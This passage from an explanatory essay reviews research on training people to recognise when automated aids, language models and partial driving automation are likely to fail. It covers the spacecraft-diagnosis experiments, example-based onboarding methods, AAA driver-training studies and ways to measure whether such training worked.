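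This difference comes almost entirely from the students who had the shorter run of correct diagnoses. Among them, none of the 22 with an earlier failure missed the final error, compared with 6 of the 22 without one. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students with an earlier failure and 3 without one missed it. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted through the longer run.

The students' checking habits did last. During the longer sessions, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and took no longer to do so. Their stated trust recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level. This need not be undertrust, because an aid that has failed once has a worse record than one that hasn't. An ideal learner might start out 80 per cent confident in the aid, as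 firmly as if she had already watched it ten times. After 15 correct diagnoses she should be 92 per cent confident, or 88 per cent if she has also seen one failure.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. A person can learn to check and still miss the error, so counting clicks or glances at the road may overstate how well a training course works.

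A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that the tendency to follow faulty decision aids "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that experts have it too. The results of the spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still made each kind of error. But the fall from 80 to 18 per cent suggests that training can make a particular error much rarer, at least for an hour or two. The review also finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and training doesn't remove those tasks.

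### Choosing which failures to teach

The Berlin researchers knew how their aid would fail because they had programmed the failures. Nobody writes such a list for an AI that has learned from data, so somebody has to discover its weaknesses before teaching them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose a method for choosing a few cases to teach from:

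1. Collect cases with known answers and estimate, for each, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. Find groups of similar cases in which the person would do better to change her habit, by relying on the AI either less or more.
3. Choose the example that would prevent the most errors if she learned from it, then the one that would prevent the most of those remaining, and so on.
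4. Let her solve each example, then show her the right answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on it.
5. Show her one case just inside the group and one just outside it, so that she can see how far the lesson applies, and ask her to write down a rule.

The method assumes that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar cases, and fall back on their old habits when they can't think of any. If that is true and they never stretch a lesson too far, choosing examples one at a time in this way guarantees that

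errors after teaching ≤ (1 − 1/e) × errors with the best possible examples + (1/e) × errors without teaching,

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a person and an AI together make 100 errors without teaching, and the best possible set of nine examples would reduce this to 40. The chosen nine would then leave at most 0.63 × 40 + 0.37 × 100, or about 62.

Real people learned less reliably. In the main experiment, 50 online workers studied nine examples and then answered 15 questions about short passages. They could leave any question to an AI, but could not see its answer. The researchers had simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, yet only 25 of the 50 workers wrote down the right lessons. Those 25 scored 63 out of 100 on average, compared with 54 for the rest, though they may also have read the passages more carefully.

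Overall, the taught workers scored about the same as 50 untaught workers who could see the AI's answers. When they answered for themselves, they scored 68, compared with 58 for the untaught group. When they left a question to the AI, they scored 51, hardly more than the 47 they would have got by choosing those questions at random. They had apparently learned something about when to rely on their own judgement, but not about when to rely on the AI's.

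### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for weaknesses and used real AI models. Their program looks for groups of cases in which people's usual choice to use or ignore the AI makes them less accurate. A language model then describes each group, and the program tests the description by looking for cases outside the group that fit it and cases inside the group that don't. One description began as a highway at night in any weather, and after two rounds of corrections it specified that the highway was clear and uncongested.

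Participants had to say whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. They got 78.5 per cent right alone and 77.2 per cent with an AI that was right 79 per cent of the time, so the AI's help did not improve their accuracy. Those who had taken the lessons got 82.6 per cent right with the AI. They also answered faster and pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25 per cent of cases, rather than 16 per cent. Knowing more about a system's weaknesses can therefore lead people to use it more.

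A simpler course, with feedback on examples from another program but no descriptions of the groups, produced 80.4 per cent. The 2.2-point gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance, so the descriptions may have added little to ordinary practice with feedback.

Even the participants who had not been taught had seen a card showing the AI's accuracy in various conditions. The card listed 62 per cent for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86 per cent for pictures with none. These rates were of little use, because anyone who knew how many lights the picture contained would not have needed the AI.

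The lessons did not help with exam questions. People answered 53 per cent correctly on their own, 75 per cent with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and 74 per cent with its help after the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had little to gain by overruling the model because it was so much better than they were. Its explanations also sometimes included signs of uncertainty, so users had some warning even without the lessons.

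### Lessons about language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern to teach. They measured this with two quantities:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors,

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

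The imaginary car that Ann, Ben and Carla drove failed 100 times. Crossing vehicles were involved in 91 of those failures, and the car handled only 9 crossings correctly. The lesson "watch out for crossing vehicles" therefore has a coverage of 91 per cent and an error ratio of about 10. Few lessons about real systems could be this useful.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group of cases as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Among school mathematics problems, they found five such groups for GPT-3.5, accounting for 38 per cent of its errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o, accounting for 11 per cent. A user who learned to recognise that group perfectly would still face the other 89 per cent of GPT-4o's errors. Better models may leave less to teach because their remaining errors are more scattered, although grouping the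 problems differently might reveal other patterns.

Another possibility was that the program had described the weaknesses badly. When it had to recover known weak spots of GPT-3.5 in exam mathematics, its descriptions scored 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A simpler method, giving another language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored 4.5, though it did not do this well in every test.

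The researchers also questioned using exam scores to judge the lessons. Suppose an AI gets 45 per cent of law questions right and the user gets 40. Learning that the AI is poor at law won't improve her answers unless she can ask somebody else. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, taught them the descriptions from the earlier study, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting the AI's failures.

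This result is promising, but the study's design was weak. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untaught comparison group. The lessons also misled them on some subjects. Correct predictions rose from 13 to 87 per cent for questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions, which can leave users worse off than if they had been taught nothing.

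### Driver training

Most drivers learn about partial driving automation by trial and error, and some of its failures are frequent. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a report for the AAA Foundation, cites road tests of five such systems in which something went wrong about once every 8 miles. Nearly three-quarters of these events involved lane keeping. A driver will soon learn to watch for lane-keeping problems, but if she is like the students in the spacecraft, that experience won't make her check whether the car can brake for a crossing truck.

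Formal training could fill this gap, but the two experiments in the report, with 60 drivers each, are discouraging. In the first, all the drivers learned what the systems did and where they failed. A third also answered questions and received feedback, and another third learned about distraction and overtrust. The second experiment compared videos with lessons in a real car, and passive demonstrations with practice. Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and lessons in the car were more effective than videos in the second.

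The drivers then used a simulator, where they met situations the systems could not handle reliably. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off. But every driver had received some training by then, so the experiments compared types of training and did not test whether training was better than none. With only 15 or 20 drivers in each group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate difference. The results hinted that lessons in the car helped most in situations like those practised, while videos helped across a wider range, but Zhang and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

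In an earlier study from the report's review, drivers who practised with a collision-warning system in a simulator understood it better, trusted it more and drove more safely than those who only read about it.

Training can help only the drivers who take it. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), researchers lent people an electric Ford for a 107-mile drive and left training materials in it without telling them to use any. Half could watch a video while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route, and more than 80 per cent of this group completed most or all of the lessons. Reported use was higher for the lessons than for the video or a printed flip-book.

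Real owners would probably be less diligent than these drivers, who knew they were in a study and thought the car was a prototype. The researchers had also picked quiet stretches of road where a lesson would not be dangerous, and they did not test whether the lessons worked. Still, the result suggests that drivers with little interest in manuals may be interested in learning. In focus groups, owners said they preferred to learn in the car, though they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff.

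### The costs of staged failures

A training course has to include more failures than real use does, or trainees would wait months to see one. This can lead them to overestimate how often the system fails. The aid in the first spacecraft experiment missed two of its ten practice faults. If a trainee treated those ten as a normal sample, she would put its reliability at 80 per cent. By the same formula as before, she would need to see 190 successes in a row before her estimate reached 99 per cent. If the system were that good, she might waste a lot of effort in the meantime. Trainers can reduce this problem by saying that they staged the failures and giving the real rate, although people who overlook how clips were selected may also overlook how the practice faults were.

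Lessons also go out of date. Mozannar and colleagues note that people have to update their picture of an AI whenever it changes. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5's five weak areas in school mathematics and then switched to GPT-4o would have had no good reason to keep avoiding at least four of them, because those four no longer met the standard for being listed as weak. New software can also create weaknesses, and a driver who has practised on the old version may be overconfident in the new one. An automated search for weaknesses could be rerun after each update, but users would still have to learn the results.

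Using a system can keep people's knowledge of it current only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot's record affected how much people relied on it only when they learned the right answers. Someone who asks about a contract or a rash may never learn them. Jones and colleagues also cite research in which people adjusted how much they relied on a poor human adviser without any feedback, for instance when the advice was much worse than their own guesses. This suggests that users could test a chatbot on subjects they know well, but the results may be a poor guide to how it performs on other subjects.

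A user could instead check a random sample of answers against a reliable source. If the chatbot gets one answer in 10 wrong, 22 checks give her a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If it gets one in 100 wrong, she needs 230 checks for the same chance. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to discover common failures, but most people will need somebody else to find the rare and dangerous ones and show them.

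### Measuring whether training worked

Training, like a message about failures, should reduce reliance only where the system is weak. Ventura and colleagues likewise argue that the aim is for users to recognise when the system is more or less reliable and adapt to that, rather than to shift their average trust. Average trust can be the same after a good training course and a bad one.

Suppose an office gives an AI 1,000 tasks. Its answers are right 95 per cent of the time on 800 of them, but only 30 per cent of the time on the other 200. Before any training, the staff accept 90 per cent of its answers to both kinds of task. One training course makes them warier of the AI in general, and they accept 75 per cent of its answers to both kinds. Another teaches them to recognise the tasks the AI does badly, and they accept only 15 per cent of its answers to those and still accept 90 per cent of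 the rest.

| Course | Accepted on strong tasks | Accepted on weak tasks | Accepted overall | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 162 | 738 |
| Frightening | 75% | 75% | 75% | 135 | 615 |
| Targeted | 90% | 15% | 75% | 57 | 693 |

Both courses reduce overall reliance equally, but the targeted one removes far more errors and loses fewer good answers. A researcher who recorded only how often staff used the AI could not tell the courses apart.

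The online training that Merriman, Revell and Plant tested in a simulator produced results close to those of the targeted course, although the groups were small and the drivers were tested just after training. A stricter test would be to retest the drivers weeks later and include a weakness the training had not covered. The spacecraft experiments suggest that they would do worst on that weakness.
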